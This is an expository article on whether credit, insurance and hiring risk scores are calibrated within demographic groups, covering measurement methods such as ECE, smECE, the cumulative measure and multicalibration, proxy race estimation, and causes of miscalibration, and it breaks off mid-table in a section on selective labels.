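# Calibration of predictions across groups in lending, insurance and hiring

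## What it means for a prediction to be calibrated for a group

Lenders, insurers, employers and public employment offices use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay, what a policyholder will cost, how well an applicant will do a job, or whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year. They use the predictions to decide whom to approve, what to charge, how to rank candidates and whom to help. Predictions are calibrated if they match, on average, what later happens. Group calibration is the stricter requirement that they do so within each group of interest, such as men and women, or Black and White applicants.

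When predictions are not calibrated for each group, two people with the same prediction face different true risks depending on their group. A lender that treats them alike may reject or overcharge good borrowers, mostly from one group, and charge borrowers from another group too little. An employment office may pass over jobseekers who need its help.

### Scores, outcomes and calibration

A lender wants to estimate each applicant's probability of default. It starts with tabular data on past borrowers, which has one row per person and one column per fact, such as income, debts, missed payments and age of the oldest account. Another column records the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The lender fits a model, f, to this data and uses it to turn the facts, X, about a new applicant into a score, f(X). A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome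 occurs.

The word "default" needs a definition before anyone can check the score. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), conventional US credit scores predict whether a borrower will be 90 or more days late on a payment within the next eight quarters. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, says that a single yes-or-no indicator like this usually oversimplifies, because defaults differ in how much debt the lender recovers and how long it waits. The definition affects calibration because a probability of default that is right for two years will be too low for four.

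A score is calibrated if, for every value p that the model gives,

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p.

The left side is the average outcome among the people with score p. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, that average is the share who default, so one in ten applicants with a 10% score should default. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) uses this form of the condition because it also covers outcomes that are amounts. If Y is a year's claims, policyholders with a predicted cost of $600 should have claims averaging $600.

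Calibration is a weak property in two respects. First, it describes everyone at a given score together, and *Classification* cautions against reading the score as any one person's probability. The applicants scored at 10% may include some who were always very likely to default. Second, calibration does not require the model to distinguish between people. If a lender gave every applicant the overall base rate as a score, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender could not use it to choose among them.

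### Calibration within a group

For group calibration, the same equation must hold among the members of each group g:

E[Y | f(X) = p, G = g] = p.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the model gives every one of them a 10% risk of default. Suppose also that the lender approves them all, so that every outcome comes to light. (Real lenders see outcomes only for the people they accept, a difficulty known as selective labels.) The applicants belong to two groups:

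| Group | Applicants | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 720 | 9% |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 280 | 14% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The model predicts the default rate exactly for the applicants as a whole, but overpredicts it by one percentage point in group A and underpredicts it by four percentage points in group B.

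The two errors must cancel. If a score is calibrated overall, the group errors at that score, weighted by each group's share of the people who receive it, sum to zero. Here, 0.8 × 1 point too high equals 0.2 × 4 points too low. With two groups, the smaller one always has the larger error per person, so an overall check is least informative about minorities. A lender could forecast its total defaults exactly while its prediction for a fifth of its customers was off by more than a third of the stated risk.

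*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason to want calibration within groups. If people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group, a decision-maker who notices has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. In the example, a lender that knows the last column of the table has a reason to charge members of B more than members of A with the same score. A group-calibrated score removes that reason, because group membership then adds nothing to the prediction on average.

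A model can be calibrated for each group and still give the groups different scores. If 9% of borrowers in group A and 14% in group B default, a model that gave every borrower their group's default rate as a risk score would be calibrated for both groups. However, it would not distinguish between careful and careless borrowers in the same group.

### When the score is not a probability

Many scores are not probabilities. A credit score of 650 is a position on a scale, and FICO, which produces one of the two most common US credit scores, says its score only ranks borrowers by risk. Borrowers at 760 should repay more often than borrowers at 700, whatever the actual rates. The Cleveland Fed's *Your credit score is a ranking not a score* describes a credit score as a ranking against the rest of the US population at a point in time.

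Lenders do translate scores into odds. In one illustration from FICO, ten borrowers at 660 repay for every one who does not, which comes to a default rate of about 9%. But the translation shifts. Government stimulus and lenders' payment relief pushed up repayment at a given score in the first years of the pandemic, and repayment fell back as those measures ended. Nobody can sensibly say that 650 is too high or too low a probability. One can only ask whether people at 650 default equally often in every group:

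E[Y | S = s, G = a] = E[Y | S = s, G = b],

where S is the score and a and b are any two groups. This condition is sufficiency. The name reflects the idea that the score is enough: once a lender has it, group membership does not improve the prediction. As Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, notes, it is what remains of group calibration after one drops the final "= p".

A group-calibrated score always satisfies sufficiency, because people with a score of p default at rate p in every group. Conversely, *Classification* proves that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within each group by relabelling its values. The relabelling replaces each value, such as 650, with the share of people at that value who default. Sufficiency makes this share the same in all groups, so one conversion table works for everyone.

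Miscalibration and a failure of sufficiency need different repairs. Suppose a model gives everybody a 10% risk and 14% of each group defaults. The score is miscalibrated but sufficient, and the lender can fix it by changing 10 to 14. In the example of the 10,000 applicants, sufficiency fails because 9% of group A and 14% of group B default, so no single number can replace the 10% and be right for both. The lender has to find facts that distinguish the applicants better, or use group membership, which the law may forbid.

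Real credit scores have the second fault. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years.

Sufficiency in a score does not carry over to the yes-or-no decisions a lender makes with it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most approved borrowers have a risk near 2% in one group and near 8% in another. The second group's approved borrowers will default about four times as often, even if every score is right.

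### Which direction does harm

Predictions that are too high can help or harm a group, as can predictions that are too low, depending on what the model predicts and how the decision-maker uses the prediction.

| Decision | Outcome predicted | If the score is too high for a group | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or price a loan | Default | Members face refusals or higher rates than their risk warrants | Members get easier or cheaper credit than their risk warrants |
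| Set an insurance premium | Claim cost | Members pay too much | Members pay too little |
| Rank job applicants | Job performance | Members rank above people who would do as well or better | Members rank below people who would do no better |
| Give help to those at highest risk | Long-term unemployment | Members get places they needed less than others did | Members miss help they needed |

In the credit data from Bakker and colleagues, the score understates the risk of Black borrowers relative to White borrowers with the same score. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* describes the error as appearing to favour consumers in the groups more likely to fall behind. This surprises people who expect any bias in a credit score to run against disadvantaged groups. The advantage is limited to the terms a borrower gets at a given score, and does not explain why the groups'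 repayment records differ.

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" reverse in the same way, which *Classification* calls a frequent source of confusion. In hiring, the "positive" outcome is usually good performance, so a capable applicant whom the employer rejects is a false negative. In lending, the "positive" outcome is often default, so a rejected applicant who would have repaid is a false positive.

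### Which groups to examine

The choice of groups usually starts with the traits that discrimination law protects. For US lending, a law firm's summary on LexBlog lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights.

Other groups are defined by the data, such as people with thin credit files (few accounts or a short history), residents of a region, or people in an age band. These groups matter to a lender even where no law names them, because the model may have less information about them. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 3* gives the example of stale files, which no creditor has updated for some time. Among people whose last update was 7 to 20 months old, repayment rose less steeply with the score than among people with recent updates, and beyond 21 months the slope was flatter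 still. FICO sells credit scores and has an interest in which files count as scorable, but the pattern is plausible because old information predicts less. The check has to cover the whole range of scores because, if a group's slope is flatter, errors at the low and high ends can offset each other in the group's average.

A model can be calibrated for each race and each sex but not for their intersections. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk of default for 1,000 White men, 1,000 White women, 1,000 Black men and 1,000 Black women. White men and Black women default at 12%, while White women and Black men default at 8%. The default rate is then 10% within each race and each sex, but the prediction is off by two percentage points for all four intersections. Multicalibration requires calibration in many groups at once. These groups may overlap, and they can include intersections like the ones above.

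Sample size partly limits this demand. Dividing the 2,000 members of group B by sex and six age bands leaves about 167 people per cell. At a 10% risk, about 17 of them would be expected to default, too few to estimate the default rate precisely. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) raises the same problem for premiums, where correcting each group separately fails if the insurer has too little data on some groups. Researchers have mostly used short lists of groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups per dataset, including "Black Women". *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the experiments with one leading correction method combined at most three traits, for roughly 14 to 28 intersections.

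Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because one can always group together the people that any other predictor got wrong. In the example, the 1,000 applicants who defaulted are such a group, since all of them had a score of 10%. Hansen and colleagues accept the point but doubt that such groups are meaningful to ask about, since calibrating a model for them may amount to demanding perfect prediction. They choose groups by features that practitioners would consider sensitive. That seems a reasonable working rule, but it makes "calibrated by group" incomplete until someone names the groups. Hu's deeper objection is that each applicant belongs to many groups at once, so calibration by race does not settle what a score implies about a particular person.

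### Balance, disparate treatment and disparate impact

Another standard, balance, requires people with the same eventual outcome to have the same average score in every group. The model that gives all 10,000 applicants a 10% risk satisfies balance because everyone has the same score. Replacing the 10% with 9% for A and 14% for B restores group calibration but violates balance, because the members of B who repaid now have a higher risk score than the members of A who repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no model can meet both standards unless its predictions are perfect or the groups' base rates are equal.

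The law uses different concepts. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), Justice Kennedy described it as a "disproportionately adverse effect on minorities" without a legitimate rationale.

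Group calibration does not settle either legal question. If everyone in group A has a score of 9% and everyone in group B has a score of 14%, a lender that refuses applicants above 12% will approve all of group A and none of group B, even though the score is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Whether the excluded applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim in the United States depends on the statute. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allows such claims in housing, and employment law already allowed them. For credit, a rule issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in April 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize them (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

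## How group calibration is measured

An analyst checks a score for group calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group, using people whose records were not used to fit the model. Measures range from one number for the whole group to a comparison at every score. More detailed measures can reveal more kinds of error, but each comparison then uses fewer people, so chance affects it more.

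### The average error in a group

The simplest measure is the mean prediction in a group minus the mean outcome:

d_g = mean of f(X) in g − mean of Y in g.

Among the 10,000 applicants with a score of 10%, the calibration gap is +1 percentage point in group A and −4 points in group B.

The analyst can also divide predicted defaults by actual defaults, which gives 800/720 = 1.11 in group A and 200/280 = 0.71 in group B. This ratio is useful for setting prices. An insurer with a ratio of 0.71 for a group would predict 71 cents for every dollar of that group's claims. In health payment it is called the predictive ratio. Some analysts report the inverse, observed over expected. A group can have the larger error by ratio but the smaller error by difference. If the model predicts 1% for a group that defaults at 2%, the difference is only one point, but the ratio is 0.5.

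Both measures can be perfect when the score is wrong for most of the group. Suppose the lender replaces the flat 10% with a model that distinguishes between applicants, and the 2,000 members of group B come out like this:

| Score | People | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| 15% | 500 | 75 | 75 | 15% |
| 31% | 500 | 155 | 125 | 25% |
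| All | 2,000 | 280 | 280 | 14% |

The difference is now zero and the ratio is 1, because the errors at the two ends cancel. But a lender that approves everyone below 10% will see 80 defaults in this group where it expected 50.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often summarize such a pattern with a straight line. They convert each prediction p to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit

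logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(f(X))

to the members of the group. A calibrated score has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1.

If the analyst fixes the slope b at 1, the intercept again measures the average error. For group B under the flat 10% score, the intercept is 0.38, so the odds of default are about 1.5 times as high as predicted. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with low risks predicted too low and high risks too high. In the table above, the slope is about 0.63. The stale credit files that FICO examined have a similar fault, because repayment rose less steeply with the score.

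These checks take little effort, but Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) complained in *Calibration* that the calibration of risk models receives little attention in medicine, although poorly calibrated predictions can mislead doctors and harm patients. The intercept and slope also describe only a straight line, so they can miss a curved pattern of errors. If defaults exceed the predictions at both ends of the scale and fall short in the middle, the intercept can be close to 0 and the slope close to 1.

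### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows whether the relationship between a group's predictions and outcomes bends. The analyst sorts the group's members into bins of similar scores and plots the mean outcome in each bin against the mean prediction. For a calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

Drawing one curve per group also checks sufficiency, because the curves should coincide if it holds. This works even for credit scores, which have no diagonal to compare the curves with.

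*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains that the bins can have equal width or equal size. Equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the scale, and equal-size bins hold equal numbers of people. Most borrowers have a low risk of default, so equal-width bins put nearly everyone in the first one or two. Equal-size bins avoid this, but if the analyst sets them separately for each group, the third bin in group A and the third bin in group B may cover different score ranges.

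### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For group g,

ECE_g = Σ_b (n_gb / n_g) × |mean outcome in b − mean prediction in b|,

where n_g is the number of people in the group and n_gb is the number of them in bin b. In the table above, with one bin per score, the ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 points. The absolute values stop errors in different bins from cancelling.

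Errors can still cancel inside a bin. If the analyst used only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, all 2,000 people would fall in the first and the ECE would be zero. Hansen and colleagues used ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide, which is a common choice. Ten bins would recover the 3 points here, but they group borrowers with a 1% risk with borrowers with a 9% risk, whom no lender would treat alike.

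Narrower bins can instead overstate miscalibration, because the ECE uses absolute errors and chance errors therefore don't cancel out. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, with risks close to each group's base rate, and the analyst uses ten equal-size bins. Each bin in group B holds 200 people, and its default rate will typically differ from the true risk by about 2 points, so the ECE will also be about 2 points. In group A, with 800 people per bin, it will be about 0.8 points. The score would appear worse calibrated for the minority, mainly because the minority is smaller.

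More data does not fix this if the analyst keeps adding bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated score stays above a fixed positive number if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of people in each stays limited. They add that an arbitrary choice of bins lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not, which is a problem for a regulator that wants one standard for everyone. A partial remedy is to simulate outcomes from the predicted probabilities and report the ECE of the simulated data beside the real one, to show how much chance alone would produce in a group of that size.

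### The smoothed version

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with smoothing. Their measure, smECE, averages the errors of people with nearby scores before taking absolute values:

smECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K(t, f_i)(y_i − f_i)| dt.

Here f_i and y_i are person i's prediction and outcome, and K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks as f_i gets further from t. When a borrower's score moves from 9.9% to 10.1%, smECE barely changes, but the binned ECE can jump.

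The width of the bell still affects the result. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the width must equal the resulting smECE, and a short numerical search finds the value at which the two agree. Analysts therefore have nothing to tune. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) object that smECE only replaces an arbitrary choice of bins with an arbitrary choice of kernel (the shape of the bell). That is true of the measure's design, but the fixed rule prevents analysts from choosing a width that makes a model look better calibrated.

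### The cumulative measure

Another approach needs neither bins nor smoothing. The analyst sorts the n members of a group from the lowest score to the highest and keeps a running total of the errors:

C_k = (1/n) Σ_{j=1..k} (y_j − f_j), with C_0 = 0.

The estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE), also called the Kuiper statistic, is the highest value of C_k minus the lowest. This equals the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of scores, divided by n. In the table for group B, the total rises by 30 defaults over the first 1,000 people, stays level on average, and falls by 30 over the last 500. The ECCE is therefore about 30/2,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

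A plot of C_k slopes upwards where the model underpredicts and downwards where it overpredicts. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) gives an example in which the plot shows an abrupt change in calibration that is hard to notice in reliability diagrams.

The ECCE here is half the ECE because only errors in one direction count towards it. The gap can be much wider. If the errors were 3 points in each of ten equal bands of scores but alternated in sign, the ECE would still be 3 points and the ECCE would be about 0.3. Risk models' errors seldom alternate like this, so this weakness of the ECCE matters less than the noise in the ECE, but an ECCE from one report is not comparable with an ECE from another.

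The main advantage of the ECCE is a known yardstick for chance. Its standard-error scale divides it by

σ = (1/n) √(Σ_j f_j(1 − f_j)),

the standard error of the group's mean outcome if every prediction is right. For a perfectly calibrated score and a large group, ECCE/σ averages about 1.6. Tax and colleagues give an example of two models that both have an ECCE of 0.05. For one, this equals 20σ, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. For the other it equals 2σ, which could easily be chance. The absolute scale measures how large the error is, and the standard-error scale measures how strong the evidence for it is.

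In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) used both scales to evaluate a model that predicted from census survey data which households in Orange County, California, had a tablet computer. The model's ECCE was 0.041, about two and a half times the 0.016 expected by chance. After recalibration it was 0.014, slightly below the chance level.

None of these measures gives a model credit for distinguishing between people, and a model can be calibrated without doing so. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, which reflects how informative the predictions are. In its experiments with image classifiers, smECE plots without sharpness made it harder to choose between two common recalibration methods.

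### Small groups

The standard error of an observed default rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a default rate of 14%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points for a group of 2,000 people and 3.5 percentage points for a group of 100. The 95% confidence interval is about 12.5% to 15.5% for the larger group and about 7% to 21% for the smaller one.

The model's prediction of 10% lies far outside the first interval but well inside the second. A lender with data on 100 people could not distinguish a four-point error from no error. The lender would need about 480 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that error with a test at the conventional 5% significance level.

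Calibration is even harder to measure for claim amounts, because a few large claims dominate the average. Suppose annual claims average $600 per policyholder, with a standard deviation of $3,000. The standard error of a group's average is then $67 for 2,000 policyholders and $300, half the average itself, for 100.

### Many groups and the largest error

When an analyst checks many groups and reports the largest calibration error, chance inflates the result. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in every group, and each group has 100 members and a base rate of 14%. The largest error will typically be between 6 and 7 percentage points among ten separate groups, and between 8 and 9 among 50. The smallest groups have the noisiest rates, so they are the most likely to show the largest error.

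Guy and colleagues showed that the largest calibration error (ECCE) in any group can be misleading when some groups are small. They used a survey of 134,094 California households and split the data at random along features such as county and number of rooms, creating up to 1,000 overlapping groups, some with as few as ten members. Recalibration clearly improved the model by the other measures, and its overall ECCE fell from 0.057 to 0.004. But the largest ECCE in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would produce an ECCE of about 0.2 in groups like the ones that came out worst.

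Testing more groups for miscalibration increases the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and the model is calibrated for all of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It remains valid when groups overlap, but it makes real miscalibration harder to detect. In a group of 100 people with a predicted rate of 14%, the observed rate would have to differ from the prediction by about 10.5 percentage points to be significant, compared with 6.8 without the correction.

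An analyst can choose a short list of groups before looking at the outcomes, which keeps the correction for multiple comparisons small. To search for unsuspected problems, the analyst can find the worst group in one half of the data and measure its error in the other half, where the selection does not inflate it.

### Combining the groups into one number

Researchers who compare models usually want a single figure for all groups. The options differ in how much weight a small group gets. Applied to the 10,000 applicants with a flat score of 10%, and treating the observed default rates as exact, they give:

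| Summary | Group A | Group B | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 points |
| Average error, weighted by group size | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 points |
| Largest error after multiplying by population share | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 points |
| Multicalibration error of Guy and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 points |

Hansen and colleagues report the largest unweighted error of any group because averaging over groups of different sizes raises a fairness concern, as a large, well-served majority can hide a badly served minority. Theorists more often multiply each group's error by its share of the population before taking the largest. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, by Derhake, Devic and colleagues, uses these weights because a very rare group could otherwise determine the result, even though no realistic sample would include enough of its members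 to measure its error. The drawback is that errors for small groups count for less. In the table, a one-point error for the majority counts as much as a four-point error for the minority.

The measure from Guy and colleagues is a compromise. It takes the ECCE of each group k, written D_k, and scales it by the group's standard error:

M = max_k D_k × σ_0/σ_k,

where σ_0 is the standard error for the whole population. If groups have similar predictions, the scaling amounts to multiplying by the square root of the group's population share. Tax and colleagues use the same measure without σ_0, so that it is in units of standard errors. In the California survey, M fell from 0.057 to 0.017 after recalibration, in line with the other evidence.

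The model with the best overall calibration can also have a worse M than another model. In one of the Orange County experiments, Guy and colleagues predicted smartphone ownership with a logistic regression and tried several ways to improve it. Isotonic regression, which fits a single non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones, had the lowest overall ECCE, at 0.007, compared with 0.012 for three rounds of refitting with boosted decision trees. But its multicalibration error, M, was 0.045, about twice the 0.023 for the trees.

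Even after scaling, searching many groups inflates the largest D_k/σ_k. If 1,000 independent groups were all perfectly calibrated, the largest value would typically lie between 3.5 and 4, by the same large-sample theory that gives the average of 1.6. The recalibrated tablet model scored 4.5 over up to 1,000 groups, which is much weaker evidence of a remaining problem than the same score would be for one group chosen in advance. Tax and colleagues likewise treat a value of 3.9 on a medical dataset as little evidence of miscalibration.

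M also reveals errors in large groups first. It includes the whole population as one of its groups, and Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when overall calibration is poor, that error tends to mask errors in smaller groups. In the California survey, M before recalibration was exactly the overall ECCE. M is therefore useful for deciding what to repair next but unsuitable for reporting how the worst-served group fares, which requires each group's own error and its confidence interval.

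### Recent theory

Measures also differ in whether the worst group has to be the same at every score. The usual definition adds up each group's errors over all scores and then takes the largest total. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines a stricter version, swap multicalibration error, which takes the largest group error at each score and then adds these errors up. If a model is wrong for young borrowers at low scores and for rural borrowers at high scores, the stricter version counts both errors.

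Derhake and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of multicalibration error. A low value should mean that a small change to the model would make it perfectly multicalibrated, and an auditor should be able to estimate the value from a finite sample. The largest group error does not meet the first requirement. They constructed a case in which a model's largest group error is small, but halving it would require a large change to the model's predictions. The distance to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated model does not meet the second, because an undetectably small change in the true risks can move that distance from zero to 0.3. They proposed two equivalent measures that meet both requirements, one of which involves calibration on the intersections of the groups. Their examples are artificial, and it is unclear how often credit or insurance data would behave this way.

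*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records a modeller needs grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted worst-group error weighted by population share, if the list of groups may lengthen as ε shrinks. Halving ε then takes about eight times as many records, compared with about four times for overall calibration, where the number grows as 1/ε². For a fixed list of groups, the number also grows as 1/ε², but the bound increases with the number of cells into which the groups divide the population, and even ten overlapping groups can create as many as 1,024 cells.

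Insurers often want to predict how variable a cost is, as well as its average, but a correct prediction of variance can fail the usual calibration check. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, give an example with two people. One person's outcome is always 1 and the other's is always 2, so the correct predicted variance is zero for both. The check groups them together because they share a prediction, and their combined outcomes have a variance of 1/4. The correct predictions pass if the model also predicts the mean and the check groups only people who share both predictions. For two linked quantities, such as a high quantile of losses and the average loss beyond it, the number of samples needed rises to about 1/ε⁴.

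### When nobody recorded the group

All of these measures require the analyst to know who belongs to each group. US lenders record race for mortgage applications but seldom for other loans, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

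The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. An analyst can then assign each person to their most probable group, or count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities.

Mistakes in assigning people to groups usually make the measured difference between groups smaller. In the earlier example with a flat score of 10%, the method might label 400 members of B as A and 400 members of A as B. If these mistakes are unrelated to default, the 2,000 people labelled B include 1,600 true members, who default at 14%, and 400 members of A, who default at 9%. Their combined default rate is 13%, so the model's error for group B appears to be three percentage points instead of four.

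The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Surnames and addresses identify people best in segregated neighbourhoods, whose residents may have different default rates from other members of their group. Suppose the analyst labels only near-certain cases, which captures 1,600 members of B who default at 15% and misses 400 who default at 10%. The error for group B then appears to be five points. Partial counting does not solve the problem, because if members of B default more often than their neighbours in A with the same surnames, it spreads those extra defaults over both groups and understates the gap.

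Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derived an upper limit on the true error that holds whatever the pattern of mistakes:

true ECE ≤ ECE for the estimated group + min(e, √(MSE × e)).

Here e is the share of people whom the method misclassifies, MSE is the model's mean squared prediction error, and both ECEs are multiplied by the group's population share. To find e, the analyst needs a second dataset that records group membership. In a test on California census data with race removed, the limit for a model of income was 0.21, and correcting the model using the estimated groups lowered it to 0.13.

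They describe such limits as practically useful, but the guarantee is weak. In the example with 800 misclassified applicants, e is 0.08 and the limit for group B is 8.6 points, while the true value is 0.8. Dividing by the group's 20% share gives a possible error of 43 points per member, when the true error is four. The limit could rule out gross miscalibration in a large group, but it cannot show that a score is well calibrated for a minority.

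The alternative is to obtain recorded group membership from another source. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census data, so their comparison of Black and White borrowers at a score of 650 does not depend on guessing race from names. Linkage excludes people without a match, who may differ from the rest in both race and credit history. It also requires access to confidential government records, which an individual lender will rarely have. A lender can still use a smaller sample with self-reported race to measure how often the surname method errs at each score, separately for borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid, and then correct its estimates.

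## Why a score that is right on average goes wrong for a group

Calibration measures show the size and direction of the error in a group's scores, but different faults can produce the same error and need different repairs. More data on a group helps if the model had too little, but not if the outcomes were recorded incorrectly, a fault that a calibration check may not reveal.

### The features lack information that group membership carries

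A model that cannot use group membership gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded facts. Those people may still default at different rates depending on their group, because the records can omit facts that affect default. US credit files, for example, do not record savings or relatives who could cover a missed payment. If the rates differ, the model can at best predict the average rate, which is too high for one group and too low for the other.

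Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, derived a limit on such errors. They compared a model f with a benchmark that uses both the features and the group:

f*(x, g) = E[Y | X = x, G = g].

L(f) is the model's average loss, for instance the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and L* is the benchmark's loss. The difference between them is the excess loss. For squared loss, the theorem states that

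calibration error in group g ≤ 2 × √((L(f) − L*) / population share of g),

where the calibration error is the quantity that the ECE estimates. The reasoning is short. The excess squared loss equals the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the benchmark's. A group with share s and calibration error d adds at least s × d² to it, so a model with almost no excess loss cannot be far wrong for a large group.

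Because of the square, however, a small excess loss can accompany a substantial group error. If the 10,000 applicants with a flat score of 10% all have the same recorded facts, the benchmark predicts 9% for group A and 14% for group B. The model's score is then four percentage points too low for group B, but its excess loss is only 0.0004, less than half a percent of its total loss of 0.09, so a modeller who looked only at overall accuracy would barely notice the problem. The theorem limits the error to 8.9 points for B and 4.5 for A.

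Liu and colleagues split the excess squared loss into three parts. One comes from having too little data, another from restricting the model to too simple a form, and the last from not knowing the group:

E[Var(f*(X, G) | X)].

This last part is the variation in true risk between groups among people with the same features. It is zero if the features identify the group, or if group membership adds no information about risk beyond the features. More training data cannot reduce it. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary training produces group calibration if the model is flexible enough, the sample is large enough and the features roughly predict the group. A lender that removes race from its data can rely on this result only to the extent that its other data predict race, or that race adds no information about default beyond those data.

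One experiment tested the idea on census records for 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000. Leaving race and gender out of the features made calibration by group only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in each tenth of the score range. Overlap is a lenient test, since intervals can overlap even when the underlying rates differ. The records also show who is a husband or a wife, so removing the gender column removes little information about gender.

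To detect this cause, an analyst can refit the model with group membership added, even if the lender could not use that version for decisions. If the group error shrinks on new data, the permitted features lacked relevant information. If it doesn't, they may still lack some, because a model can omit useful facts and remain calibrated by group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) connects this possibility to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, which turns away creditworthy people.

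### The model is too simple, or has too little data on the group

A model can include group membership and still fit the majority's pattern to everyone. Suppose half of each group has been in the same job for a long time. In group A, 6% of these people default, compared with 12% of those with short tenure. In group B, tenure makes no difference and everyone defaults at 14%. A least-squares model that adds one effect for group and one for tenure would predict:

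| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A, long tenure | 6.6% | 6% |
| A, short tenure | 11.4% | 12% |
| B, long tenure | 11.6% | 14% |
| B, short tenure | 16.4% | 14% |

The average is right for both groups, but the errors at each score are four times as large in B.

Sorting scores into a few broad bands can have a similar effect. As with yes-or-no decisions, the groups' average risks may differ within a band even if every original score was right. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that scores with few categories will typically be miscalibrated when the groups' risks have different distributions. Repeating the check with the original scores shows whether the bands caused the miscalibration.

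A more flexible model can fit the minority's own pattern if it has enough examples. With too few, it picks up chance patterns, and its predictions for the group tend to be too extreme. Scores for people with thin credit files are also noisy, because there is little information on each person. Liu and colleagues constructed cases in which every learning method leaves an error of order 1/√(pn) in the smallest group, where p is the group's share of the population and n is the number of training records. Since pn is the number of group members in the data, a group with a quarter as many members has about twice the error.

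In their census experiment, differences between groups at the same score shrank as the training sample grew. The differences widened when the model had fewer features or when the fitting method held its coefficients closer to zero. Hansen and colleagues found that models with good overall calibration also tended to be fairly well calibrated for the groups they examined. Their five tabular datasets included credit defaults and mortgage applications. But they defined groups mostly by features that the models could use, so their result is less reassuring for a lender whose model excludes race.

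Comparing a group's error on the training data with its error on new data helps to tell the two faults apart. A model that is too simple has about the same error for the group on both. If the error appears only on new data, the model probably had too few examples.

### Only approved applicants have outcomes

A lender observes repayment only for the loans it makes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a common response, the "known good-bad" approach, in which the lender fits and checks its model on approved borrowers as if they were all the applicants. The paper warns that the results can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

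To see how, suppose again that the 10,000 applicants have the same recorded facts. This time, loan officers also read their bank statements, which never enter the data, and approve people whose statements look healthy. For rejected applicants, the table gives the defaults that would have occurred:

| | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 7,000 | 560 | 8% |
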